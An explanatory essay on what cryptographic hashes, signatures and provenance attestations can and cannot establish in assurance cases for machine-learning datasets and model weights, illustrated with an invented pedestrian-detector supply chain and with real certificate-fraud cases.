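# What signatures and provenance attestations can support in an assurance argument

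## Assurance arguments, hashes, signatures and attestations

An assurance argument is a structured chain of reasoning from evidence to a claim that a system is acceptably safe or secure. The document that presents it to a regulator or customer is called an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim concerns safety. If the system uses machine learning, the argument must also cover two things that no engineer wrote line by line: the dataset, and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which determine its behaviour afterwards. Developers often get one or both from another organisation. The accompanying evidence may be cryptographic: a hash (a short fingerprint of a file), a digital signature, or a signed statement of provenance, meaning where the file came from and the inputs and process used to make it. It is easy to read too much into such evidence, because a valid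 signature gives very different degrees of support to the claims that the file is unaltered, that the account of its origin is true, and that the data are clean and representative.

The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved" (quoted in Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025, *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*). Older practice often left those grounds unstated. For example, DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit rationale for them (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). In an assurance case, the author must explain why this particular evidence is enough. An entry such as "dataset signature verified", which could stand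 alone in a checklist, must support a stated claim, and a reviewer can ask whether it does.

### The pedestrian-detection example

In this invented case, an integrator is building a component that detects pedestrians in images from a car's front camera. It buys 400,000 labelled images from a supplier. The supplier delivers the image files, one label file with the position of every pedestrian, and a manifest that lists the other 400,001 files with a hash for each. The supplier has signed the manifest and also a statement of how it recorded, filtered and labelled the images. The integrator starts training its model from pretrained weights, which it downloads from a public model hub. The hub displays a hash of the weights file and the name of the account that uploaded it.

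The supplier is the attesting party because it makes and signs the statement. The integrator is a relying party because it uses the statement to decide whether to train on the images. The independent assessor who later reviews the integrator's safety case is also a relying party.

Real supply chains for vehicles have this layered form. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, an internet standard of June 2026, also known as RFC 9943) describes car manufacturers that buy integrated software from firms that assembled it from several suppliers' components. The manufacturers want a list of every component, a secure place to retrieve each one from, and verifiable proof of how every tier built its part. The standard covers only software, for simplicity, but Birkholz and colleagues consider the design applicable to any supply-chain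 statement. Proof of how a part was built is harder to provide for a dataset of street scenes, because nobody can record last year's scenes again, whereas an engineer can sometimes rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Adelard, the London consultancy that developed one of the two common notations, defines the basic terms in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is a reference to something that supports the claim, such as a reliability analysis report. The argument describes how the evidence supports the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) makes the human role more explicit. Where evidence is linked to a claim, the argument documents a human assessment that the evidence persuasively shows the claim to be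 true.

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a later summary, treats evidence as a measurement and splits the claim that the evidence supports into two. The measured claim states what the evidence is, for example that tests reached a certain coverage of the code and found no faults. The useful claim states what that means for the argument, for example that the program contains no unreachable code.

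Most diagrams of assurance arguments use either Adelard's CAE notation or the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The current definition of GSN is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). Here is one three-node step of the integrator's argument in both notations.

| Text of the node (invented) | In CAE | In GSN |
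|---|---|---|
| The files in the training store are the files on the supplier's signed manifest. | Claim | Goal, a rectangle |
| The manifest's signature is valid, and the hash of every stored file equals its manifest entry. An altered file would have a different hash. | Argument | Justification, an oval marked J |
| Verification log of 9 March 2026 | Evidence, a rectangle | Solution, a circle |

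A rectangle therefore holds a claim in GSN and evidence in CAE. GSN arrows run from a claim down to whatever supports it, while CAE arrows run upwards. The match in the middle row is only approximate. Most comparisons pair the CAE argument with the GSN strategy, a parallelogram that describes how several smaller claims add up to a larger one, but SCSC allows a strategy to lead only to further goals, not directly to a solution. When evidence supports a goal directly, a GSN author can put the reasoning in a justification node or leave it out.

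Many authors leave out the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. Adelard also permits a direct link between the two where the reasoning is straightforward or the audience knows it well. Rushby objects that readers then fill the gap themselves, in different ways. This is a danger with cryptographic evidence, because a security engineer and a safety assessor may have quite different ideas of what they can conclude from "signature valid".

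GSN also has context nodes, which hold information about the setting of a claim. Suppose the integrator writes "Dataset release 3" in one. Some readers will take it as background, others as an assertion that the model was trained on release 3. Rushby, drawing on work by Patrick Graydon of NASA, describes the same ambiguity in a node labelled "control system definition", and prefers to state the assertion as an assumption. For a dataset with a known hash, a goal with its own evidence is better than an assumption, because SCSC defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement and the integrator can substantiate this one.

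Larger arguments chain such steps, so that the claim of one step becomes a subclaim of the next. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the parent claim is that a test process is sound. Its subclaims are that the method of judging test outcomes is sound, that the test procedure is sound, and that the software under test is the actual software. A matching hash can support the last subclaim but is irrelevant to the other two. Bloomfield and Rushby also add a side claim that these conditions cover all the threats to sound testing. Without it, the step is only inductive, meaning that the subclaims could all be true and the parent claim still false.

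Hafver and colleagues work through an example involving a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs of a structure. Their top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. Their evidence is a comparison of hit rates on a set of test images, which they treat as strong for the purposes of the example. Because this evidence covers only images, the argument also needs the claim that experts looking at images do about as well as experts on site. They record a doubt about that claim, known in the field as a defeater, which is that experts might find more cracks in person. They cannot dismiss the doubt, so they mark the top claim "uncertain", and a signature on the test images would not have changed that result.

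Writing an argument in either notation does not make it true. SCSC states that GSN documents what an author asserts and leaves the reader to judge whether the support is adequate.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes a file of any length and returns a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Computing a hash requires no secret, and the same bytes always give the same value. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash. Different files with equal hashes must exist, because there are more possible files than hash values, but nobody has published a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

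A hash does not identify who produced it, so someone who swaps images in transit can also write a new manifest to match. The signature is meant to prevent this.

1. The supplier generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key.
2. The supplier computes the hash of the manifest and, with the private key, a signature over it.
3. The integrator feeds the manifest, the signature and the public key to a verification program, which returns "valid" or "invalid".
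4. The integrator computes the hash of each of the 400,001 files and compares it with the entry in the manifest.

One signature is enough for the whole delivery because the manifest's hashes identify the exact contents of every file listed. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total about 12.8 megabytes, which is small compared with the images. An integrator who stops after step 3 has verified the list but has not yet verified any images.

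Step 3 also depends on having the right public key, because an impostor can generate a key pair and sign with it as easily as the supplier can. A certificate addresses this by tying a public key to a name in a statement signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities. The usual format is X.509. The integrator checks the authority's signature with the authority's public key, which it must already hold, and then takes the supplier's key from the certificate. The integrator can be no more confident that the key is the supplier's than the authority's identity check justifies.

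Birkholz and colleagues warn that a signature may fail to verify after its expiry date even though the signed item is still good. A signature may also verify even though the signed information has since turned out to be unreliable.

### The parts of an attestation

When someone signs a file directly, the signature means whatever the signer and verifier have agreed it means. It might identify who produced the file or mark the file as fit for some purpose. SLSA, a project that writes security specifications for software supply chains, compares such a signature to a single bit of information on its page *Software attestations*. In an attestation, the signer writes an explicit statement about the artifact (here a dataset or a weights file) and signs that statement. The signature then establishes only who made the statement.

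The supplier's statement about the images might look like this, in simplified and wholly invented form:

```
STATEMENT
  type             supply-chain statement, version 1
  subject
    name           manifest-release-3.txt
    digest         sha256: 7c1e...a904
  predicate type   dataset preparation record, version 1
  predicate
    recorded       14 cars, 3 cities, March to October 2025
    filtered       dropped blurred and near-duplicate frames
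    labelled       two annotators per image; a third settles conflicts
SIGNATURE
  key              supplier's data-release key
  value            3045...9b1f
```

The subject identifies what the statement is about. A digest is a hash, in this case of the manifest, which contains the hashes of the files. The predicate is whatever the supplier wants to assert about the subject. Programs use the predicate type to determine how to read the predicate. The signature covers the whole statement, so moving the predicate to another dataset, or changing "two annotators" to "three", would invalidate it.

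The field names follow in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a widely used format for such statements. A subject is matched by digest alone, and its name is optional. The attestation therefore still applies if the integrator renames the manifest, but not if it changes a single character inside the file. A subject may also carry several digests from different hash functions, and matching any one of them is enough. If a statement lists a SHA-256 digest beside one from an older function that attackers can defeat, a program that accepts any matching digest will accept a substitute file that matches only the older one. The specification therefore requires both sides to agree on acceptable algorithms, and the integrator should write its own short list into the checking procedure.

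The integrator's software can check the signature, the digest and the layout of the predicate, but it cannot check from this statement whether two annotators looked at each image. That remains true even if the supplier enters the statement in a transparency log, a public record to which people can add signed statements but from which nobody can remove one unnoticed.

### Two official meanings of "attestation"

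Birkholz and colleagues set two official definitions of "attestation" side by side, including one from NIST, the US standards agency, and advise writers to qualify the term. In the NIST definition, a device signs a set of measurements held in secure hardware, such as a record of the software loaded at startup, and whoever requested them validates the signature and the measurements. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes the roles involved. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party decides what to do. For example, a bank's server might refuse to deal with another machine until it has the verifier's result.

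The other definition comes from ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary of conformity assessment, and NIST also uses it in guidance on software supply chains. Under this definition, attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. The definition does not require hardware or mention signatures. *Attestation*, from the European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X, reproduces a note to the definition that calls the result a "statement of conformity" and cautions that it provides no contractual or other legal guarantee by itself.

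The supplier's statement above fits neither definition. It contains no hardware measurements, and it reports what the supplier did without declaring that this met any requirement. If the supplier had added "and the labels passed the acceptance test in our contract", the statement would have been an attestation in the ISO sense, and a relying party would have needed to ask who ran the test and against what criteria.

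From here on, "attestation" alone has SLSA's broader sense of a signed statement by an identified party about an artifact. "Hardware attestation" means a device's signed measurements, and "statement of conformity" means a declaration that requirements have been met. "Claim" and "evidence" keep their meanings from assurance arguments. Engineers working on signing formats also use "claim" for a single field in a signed token, and those working on hardware attestation use "evidence" for a device's report about itself.

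## Separating three claims about an artifact

Before checking the supplier's signature, the integrator should write down which claim it expects the result to support, because a signed delivery of images could be taken to support at least three.

- Integrity claim: the artifact is the same, byte for byte, as the one that the supplier signed.
- Provenance claim: the supplier's account of the artifact's origin and processing is true.
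- Data-quality claim: the data are free of harmful contamination, correctly labelled and representative of the conditions of use.

A signature check directly supports only the integrity claim, and only for the period after signing. If somebody replaced an image the day before the supplier signed it, the replacement will pass the check.

### How the claims come apart

A file can be unaltered and still carry a false claim about its origin. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Nikon Rumors contributor Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signature was valid under C2PA, a standard for signed records of where an image came from. The file had not changed since the camera signed it, so the integrity claim was true, but nobody had photographed the scene. Digital Camera World's *Nikon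 revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon suspended its C2PA service and announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate issued to date.

Ordinary mistakes have the same effect. Suppose the supplier's export script also picks up 6,000 images from a folder that only one person had annotated. The manifest lists them, the signature is valid and every hash matches, but the statement "two annotators per image" is false for those 6,000.

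Pal, Paulos and Schantz describe this gap for ordinary software in *Assuring SW Supply Chains Against Indirect Attacks*, a submission from Raytheon BBN to NIST. In the SolarWinds attack, the build process used malicious source files in place of the approved ones, and the company's signature covered the result. A reviewer could have confirmed that the approved source was sound and that the finished program passed its tests, and still have missed the substitution, because nothing linked that source to that program. Pal and colleagues would therefore attach evidence for several separate claims to a signed program, including that this exact program passed the required tests, that it came only from approved source code and imports, and that the source contains only code that a requirement or change request called for.

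The provenance claim can also be true while the data-quality claim is false. The supplier's statement that the recordings came from 14 cars in three cities between March and October 2025 may be accurate. But the dataset has no pedestrians in heavy winter clothing on dark, snowy streets, and the integrator needs such examples if its customers will drive in Finland in January. Labels can fail in a similar way. If the supplier's instructions told annotators to skip people on scooters, two annotators will agree on thousands of images, a third will have no disagreement to settle, and the detector will learn to ignore people on scooters.

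The integrity claim can be false even when the artifact is still suitable for its purpose. If the integrator's storage software rewrites a date in the header of each image, 400,000 hashes will fail to match, but every pixel will be unchanged and the images will be as suitable as before. However, the integrator will no longer be entitled to apply the supplier's statement to these files, because the statement identifies the files it covers by hash.

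### From something measured to something useful

Separating the measured claim from the useful one makes any gap between them visible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, ask for a written justification of each, so a reviewer can accept one and reject the other. An author usually gets from the measured claim to the useful one by citing an outside theory, which may need its own assurance case.

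Applied to the images, this separation turns three short phrases into quite different undertakings.

1. "The signature verifies" is a measured claim. In full, it might read: on 9 March 2026 a named program accepted the signature on the manifest under a named public key, and all 400,001 hashes matched. The verification log is sufficient evidence for this. To get from there to "the files are unaltered since signing", the integrator relies on the theory of hash functions and signatures, plus the fact that the key is the supplier's and that nobody else could use it. The cryptographic part of that justification is strong and is the same for every file.
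2. "The images are as described" needs a theory about people. The supplier must have known what happened on each recording day and each labelling shift, and must have reported it honestly and completely. The matching hash shows only that the statement is about these files.
3. "The images are fit to train on" needs a theory about machine learning and roads, namely what a detector learns from such images and how the streets of three cities compare with the streets where the car will drive. Cryptography contributes nothing to this step beyond fixing which images are under discussion.

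The weak steps are easy to skip when one phrase covers all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a playing card. Learning that a card is an ace gives some support to the claim that it is the ace of hearts, which is red, but it does not support "the card is red", since the card could be the ace of clubs. The measured claim is "the card is an ace", and the evidence for it is irrelevant to the colour. They therefore require support for every part of a compound claim. "Release 3 is the supplier's genuine, correctly labelled dataset" is also a compound claim. A signature check supports "the supplier's", but a hurried reader may assume it supports "correctly labelled" too.

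Sometimes the exercise shows that the measured claim itself is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a wartime case in which the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. Damaged planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the data covered only these planes, they showed where a plane could take hits and survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where there were no holes, rather than on the fuselage, where the higher count had seemed to justify it.

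The supplier's statement that it "dropped blurred and near-duplicate frames" points to a possible case of the same error. Suppose the integrator inspects 1,000 of the delivered images, all of which passed the blur filter, and finds nearly every label correct. Frames tend to blur in rain, in poor light and when the car turns quickly, and pedestrians are also harder to see in those conditions. The inspection supports the measured claim "labels are correct on images sharp enough to pass the filter", but the integrator needs a further argument, or further images, before it can claim anything about wet nights. The attestation proves nothing about quality, but it is still useful because the integrator might not have known about the filter without it.

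### The words "as attested by identity A"

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS, offers another division that authors are likely to meet. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), approved on 29 September of that year, recommends that whoever produces a model make signed claims about it and that consumers set policies about whose claims to accept. It sorts the claims into three types:

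| Type | Form of the claim | Invented example for the images |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Artifact X has this digest, as attested by identity A | The supplier attests that the release 3 manifest has digest 7c1e...a904 |
| Provenance | Artifact X came from process P with inputs I, as attested by identity A | The supplier attests that 14 cars recorded the frames and that it filtered out the blurred ones |
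| Generic property | Artifact X has property P, as attested by identity A | The supplier attests that 99% of the labels are correct |

The coalition writes mainly about models but considers the approach applicable to datasets too. It added the generic type because machine learning needs claims that software supply chains usually don't need, such as a model's benchmark score.

The names overlap with those of the integrity, provenance and data-quality claims, but the coalition is classifying the contents of attestations, while an assurance argument needs claims about the artifact itself. The difference lies in the phrase "as attested by identity A", which has two readings. "The labels are 99% correct, as attested by the supplier" may mean that the supplier said so, or that the labels are 99% correct and the supplier vouches for it. A valid signature supports the first reading, but an argument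 about pedestrian detection needs the labels to be correct. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, deleting "as attested by identity A" turns a measured claim into a useful one, and the author has to justify that step.

A valid signature does not guarantee that the signed information is true. The coalition itself writes that if the signature is valid, "consumers can believe the information contained in the attestation", which is false when taken alone. The signature on the flying pug was valid, and so is the signature on a manifest that includes 6,000 images from the wrong folder. A consumer who relied on either signature would have believed something untrue.

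The coalition's own text offers a reply, because the sentence follows an instruction that consumers first decide whether they want to trust the identity behind the claims, and only then validate the signature. With that condition, the reasoning is broadly sound. The consumer already trusts A on this subject, the signature shows that the statement came from A unchanged, and so the consumer accepts the statement. The belief comes from the trust in A, and the signature prevents the consumer from extending that trust to an impostor's words. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the consumer has good grounds to trust A on the subject in question. An integrator may have good grounds to trust a supplier to guard its private key, weaker grounds to trust its count of annotators, and almost none to trust its opinion on whether the images suit a car that the supplier has never seen.

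Elsewhere, the same document omits the condition again. The coalition correctly observes that consumers can attribute everything under the signature to the producer. As an example, it says they can be assured that a model's performance on a test dataset exceeds a threshold if the attestation includes that result. But attribution alone would assure them only that the producer reported the result. The coalition also states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and that producers must add testing, validation and documentation. Anyone who cites the document for the value of signing should cite that passage too.

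If an attesting party is found to have made a false claim, the coalition suggests that consumers can trust that party less. This sanction is reasonable if someone discovers the falsehood soon and little has happened in the meantime. But in a safety case, discovery can take a very long time, and the detector may already be in thousands of cars.

### Forged certificates and false certificates

Two industrial frauds involving paper certificates show why it matters which claim has failed. An aircraft engine part comes with an Authorised Release Certificate, which certifies that it is airworthy. According to the UK Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, the parts trader AOG Technics sold over 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates between January 2019 and July 2023. Most were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine.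 The company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, altered genuine certificates on his home computer, wrote false shipping memos to suggest that AOG had bought directly from manufacturers such as Safran, and invented sales and quality managers whose names appeared on the documents.

The scheme ended in 2023 when an airline asked Safran to check a certificate and Safran recognised it as a fake. Aviation authorities in Britain, the United States and the European Union issued alerts, and airlines grounded planes. According to the Serious Fraud Office, airlines and manufacturers lost over £39.3 million. Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025 and was sentenced to four years and eight months in February 2026.

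Digital signatures could have exposed this fraud much earlier. If Safran had signed its certificates digitally, Zamora's alterations would have made the signatures invalid. However, buyers would have had to insist on Safran's signature, because Zamora could have generated a key pair for the quality manager he invented. A signature also does not tie a certificate to a physical part, so a dishonest trader could still have sent an authentic certificate with a different part. This is easier with a dataset, since its hash ties the signed statement to the files.

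The aviation industry has reached a similar conclusion. Aviation Week's *Unapproved Aircraft Parts May Be More Of A Problem Than You Realize* reports that an industry coalition recommended digitally signed release certificates. GE Aerospace published a later survey of coalition members and others, in which 70% of respondents had taken steps towards digital certificates and similar verification tools.

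The same tools would not have exposed the false test results at Kobe Steel. In November 2017, the Japanese metals producer reported that its plants had altered figures on test certificates when aluminium and copper products missed the strength or dimensions agreed with customers (Kobe Steel, 2017). In some cases, staff measured one segment of a product where the agreement called for two, and filled in an estimate for the other. The certificates were still authentic, because the company named on them had issued them through its normal channels and nobody had altered them on the way to the customer. If Kobe Steel had signed them digitally, every signature would have verified. A customer who called to ask whether a certificate was authentic, as the airline asked Safran, would have heard that it was.

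A second signature from inside the company would probably not have helped either, because the production, quality control and quality assurance departments all took part at several sites, and the practice had gone on for more than five years. Kobe Steel found the problem by comparing test reports with the underlying test data. It also decided to send results directly from test devices to a server and lock them against later changes. The equivalent for the image supplier would be an annotation tool that records each annotator's labels where project managers cannot edit them.

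By March 2018, Kobe Steel (2018) had listed 525 affected customers from its original announcements and 163 from cases that came to light after it appointed an outside committee. A Tokyo court fined the company ¥100 million in March 2019. The Japan Times (2019) reports that three plants sent out about 300 falsified certificates in the year to September 2017, and that prosecutors said the practice had lasted more than 40 years. The US Justice Department later told the company that the department needed no further documents, and Kobe Steel wrote in *Conclusion of the Request for Document Production* that it expected no enforcement action in the US.

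The false certificates alone did not establish whether the products were unsafe. Staff had falsified results where they judged from experience that quality would not suffer, and by March 2018 the company had completed safety verification for 520 of the original 525 customers. It could not do this alone, because a materials maker has difficulty judging how substandard metal will affect a customer's finished product. Similarly, even an honest dataset supplier with excellent records cannot establish that its images are fit for a particular car without knowing where and how people will drive it.

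### Authentic records and reliable records

Archivists drew this distinction long before people began signing datasets. Luciana Duranti, in *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995), calls a record authentic if it is the document it claims to be, and reliable if a user can treat it as standing for the fact it records. In her example, a certificate of citizenship is reliable if an official can treat it as the fact that the person is a citizen. By these definitions, AOG's certificates were not authentic, while Kobe Steel's were authentic but unreliable.

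Duranti argues that authentication cannot make a record more reliable than it was at its creation. An electronic message written without a set form or controlled procedure "does not become reliable when electronically sealed or time stamped". A passage in the Society of American Archivists' glossary connects reliability with a document's creation and authenticity with its transmission. For the image supplier's statement, the dividing point is the moment of signing. The signature helps a reader judge what happened to the statement afterwards, but not how anyone came to write "two annotators per image".

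Duranti traces reliability to two factors, the completeness of the record's form and the degree of control over the procedure for making it. She compares two memos from a manager to an employee. One carries the manager's signature and has passed through the records office, while the other went straight to the employee's e-mail address without any control. Both are originals, but a reader may act on the first and should verify the second. She says users need to know that a competent person with a duty or direct interest to be accurate made the record under controlled circumstances, as part of regular work, and within a reasonable time of the events. An integrator can ask its supplier about each of these points. A statement about labelling done in May that a sales manager compiled from memory in December is weak on all of them.

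The Kobe Steel case shows how strict a procedure must be to count as "controlled". The company's certificates were complete in form and came out of a regular procedure run by people whose job was to get the figures right. But staff could overwrite test data already in the system, and the people meant to check them sometimes joined in. Duranti claims only that records which are both reliable and authentic can be presumed truthful, so such records may still be false.

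Her terms also need care in a safety case, where engineers usually take "reliability" to mean the probability that a system works without failure. "The supplier's statement is true" is therefore safer wording than "the supplier's statement is reliable". A record can also be authentic, reliable and true while the data it describes are poor. For example, a scrupulous log can accurately describe a dataset whose recordings come from only three cities.

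### Wording the claims for the pedestrian detector

An author can guard against overreading by deciding in advance what each kind of evidence may establish. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, a design for automated checks before engineers release or deploy a product, makes this a formal rule. Each source of evidence has a profile that lists the properties it can establish, and the source does not write its own profile. For an item of evidence *e* from source *s*:

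trusted(*e*) = claimed(*e*) ∩ permitted(*s*)

The symbol ∩ means that only properties on both lists count. The evidence for a claim is sufficient only if the trusted properties of the passing items together include everything the claim requires and no item relevant to the claim reports a failure.

Suppose "release 3 is fit to train on" requires unaltered files, correct labels and coverage of the driving conditions, and the integrator submits the signature check as evidence for all three. The profile for a signature check permits only "unaltered since signing", so correct labels and coverage remain unsupported. Koch's strict version also rejects any item submitted as evidence for more than its profile allows. The rule cannot correct a careless profile, and people still have to decide what goes into one, but they can do so calmly and once, before a delivery date is at stake.

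The table below applies the same discipline to wording that the integrator might find in its own draft. The dates and thresholds are invented.

| Poorly worded claim | Corrected wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The dataset is authentic." | Every file in the training store has the hash listed for it in the manifest that the supplier signed for release 3. | A valid signature on the manifest, a comparison of all 400,001 hashes, and grounds for accepting the key as the supplier's |
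| "The pretrained weights are genuine." | The weights file that training started from has the hash that the hub displayed on 2 March 2026 for the named account's upload. | A hash comparison and a dated copy of the hub's page. A claim about who trained the model needs separate evidence. |
| "The signature proves double annotation." | (a) The supplier stated that two annotators labelled each image. (b) Two annotators labelled each image. | For (a), the signed statement and a valid signature. For (b), annotation logs that the supplier's managers cannot edit, or an audit with access to the original records |
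| "Provenance verified." | Fourteen cars recorded the images in the three named cities between March and October 2025. | Recording logs and position data from the cars, compared with a sample of the images |
| "The supplier guarantees label quality." | Under the integrator's own labelling rules, at most 1% of visible pedestrians in release 3 lack a correct label. | Independent relabelling of a random sample, with the statistical uncertainty stated |
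| "The data are clean." | The searches listed in the test plan found no planted trigger patterns and no copies of test images in release 3. | The search results, and the rate at which each search finds problems that someone has inserted on purpose |
| "The data are representative." | Release 3 contains at least 2,000 images for each combination of light, weather and road type in which the car may operate. | A count against the written operating conditions, and a justification that these categories and this number are adequate |

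## What a verified hash or signature shows

Cryptography directly supports only the integrity claim, and only if the check is complete and several conditions hold that no verification program can test.

### Checking a signed model or dataset

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) is an example of a signature format built for large collections of files. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, and uses the file layout of Sigstore, a public service for signing software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an OMS signature as a separate file that contains a signed manifest of the model's files, much like the supplier's manifest for release 3. The manifest can cover weights, configuration files and datasets, although *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues,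 2025) listed dataset signatures as future work two months earlier.

Signing one manifest is safer than signing each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that with separate signatures, a user could combine weights from one release with a configuration file from another, and every signature would still verify.

The procedure below follows the order that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends, applied to the supplier's images.

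1. Check the signer's identity against a written policy. The policy names whose signature the integrator accepts for this dataset.
2. Check the signature on the manifest and the certificate behind it. Until both have passed, the name checked in step 1 means nothing.
3. Compare every file's hash with its manifest entry, and reject the delivery if any differ. The hashes must come from the bytes now on disk, because those that a download program saved earlier are no substitute.
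4. Compare the lists of file names in both directions. A file on the manifest may be missing from the disk, and the disk may hold extra files that the manifest omits. Reject both, apart from exceptions that the policy names, such as the signature file itself.
5. Apply any other rules in the policy. The coalition's example is a ban on models in pickle format, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file.

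Red Hat demonstrates a verification failure with one of IBM's Granite language models. The demonstrator signs the model, verifies it successfully, and then deletes one configuration file. The second verification fails with the message "Signature mismatch", although the weights have not changed. An altered file could produce the same message, so the integrator's log should also list which files failed and how.

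The verification program needs checking too, because a counterfeit program could print "valid" for anything. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends comparing the program's hash with an expected value during installation.

NVIDIA has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, a public model hub. IBM signs Granite models with the same software but calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the format, reported in 2025 that Google was prototyping its use.

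The publisher that signs a model may not have trained it. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, and its illustration of the "Signed" badge shows a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A user who verifies that model learns that NVIDIA published these bytes, but must rely on NVIDIA's handling of the model before signing for any link to what Meta trained. The coalition also recommends signing models at the end of training, since an insider could alter a model between training and publication.

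### The conclusion and its conditions

If every step succeeds, the integrator can conclude that someone used this key to sign these bytes. The integrator can't tell from the signature whether that person was the supplier's release manager or a thief.

To get from this conclusion to "these are the supplier's files, and we trained on them", the argument must support or assume five conditions. The program can still report success if one of them is false, so the failure will usually appear elsewhere.

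| Condition | How a failure would show |
|---|---|
| The algorithms are sound: nobody can forge a signature or make a different file with the same hash. | Published research or a warning from a standards body. The forged signature itself would look normal. |
| Only the supplier's authorised staff could use the key or signing account. | A signed release or log entry that the supplier does not recognise, or a notice of a break-in |
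| The integrator expected the right identity. | A mismatch when someone confirms the identity with the supplier by another route. Genuine deliveries may also fail the check. |
| The manifest covers everything that the training program loads. | A file in the program's record of opened files that is absent from the manifest |
| Nothing changed between the check and the use. | A failed comparison when someone repeats the check at loading time |

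### Control of the key, and what Sigstore does not guarantee

A supplier that signs with one long-lived key must protect it for years. Sigstore offers an alternative called keyless signing, which still uses a key, but only for a few minutes.

1. The signer logs in to an account with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub.
2. The signer's software creates a key pair in memory. It sends the public key and proof of the login to Sigstore's certificate authority.
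3. The authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the account, and enters the certificate in a public log.
4. The software signs the artifact, records the signature in a second public log, and discards the private key.

The verifier later uses the time in the signature log to check that the signing happened while the certificate was valid. An old key stolen from a disk is therefore no longer a danger, but security now depends on the account. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that a valid signature guarantees only that the signer logged in with that identity at that time. It does not guarantee that the signer was entitled to log in, that the signer should have signed this artifact, or that the artifact is "good". The *Security model and considerations* of PyPI, the main Python package registry, likewise describes a valid signature as proof of access to an identity.

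An attacker who takes over the supplier's account can sign anything that relying parties accept from that account. An attacker who controls the identity provider can do the same for all of the provider's accounts, and one who controls Sigstore's certificate authority can obtain a certificate in any name. Sigstore recommends protecting accounts with a second factor such as a hardware key, but verifiers cannot tell from the login protocol whether the account holder uses one, so the integrator has to ask the supplier.

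The public logs make misuse easier to discover if somebody reads them. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the certificate authority does not monitor its own log, and misbehaviour by Sigstore's services might go undetected if no third party does. Under the threat model, an insider with access to the signing account can produce a signature that verifies, but this leaves a public entry that the company may notice. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of the model-signing software, goes further than the threat model supports when it says that monitoring signing events helps ensure that a rogue insider cannot release new models as if the company had signed them. An integrator who wants to rely on the log should find out who at the supplier watches it and how quickly they would tell customers.

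### The identity to expect

Sigstore can show that a particular account signed the manifest, but the integrator must decide which account is the right one. The integrator specifies that account in the OMS verification command by giving an identity and an identity provider. Both matter because the same e-mail address could belong to accounts at two providers, one of which may check addresses less carefully. The integrator must also decide which Sigstore installation to accept, since organisations can run private ones.

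These values can contain small errors. IBM's instructions give the expected identity as granite.preview@ibm.com in the text and Granite.Preview@ibm.com in the command. A program that compares identities character by character will accept only one of them. This error would be noticeable because a genuine model would fail the check. But if an integrator copies the expected identity from a fraudster's download page, the check will succeed.

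The supply contract is a better source. If there is no contract, as with the pretrained weights, the integrator can record the identity behind the first release and check whether it changes in later releases. PyPI suggests this approach and treats a different publisher for a new release as a possible sign that someone has taken over the project. This approach does not help if the first identity was wrong.

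### A hash beside the file compared with a signed hash

The pretrained weights in the pedestrian example have no signature, only a hash on the hub's web page. A matching hash is good evidence that the download is complete and undamaged, and it shows that the integrator received the file described on that page. But the hash has the same weakness as an unsigned manifest, since anyone who can replace the weights on the hub can probably replace the hash too.

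The hash is more useful if it comes from somewhere the attacker does not control. If the developer printed the hash in a paper two years ago, someone who takes over the hub today cannot change it. A list of hashes that a curator made while collecting images from the web can also reveal later substitutions. The integrator's copy of the hub's page, made on 2 March 2026, protects only against changes after that date.

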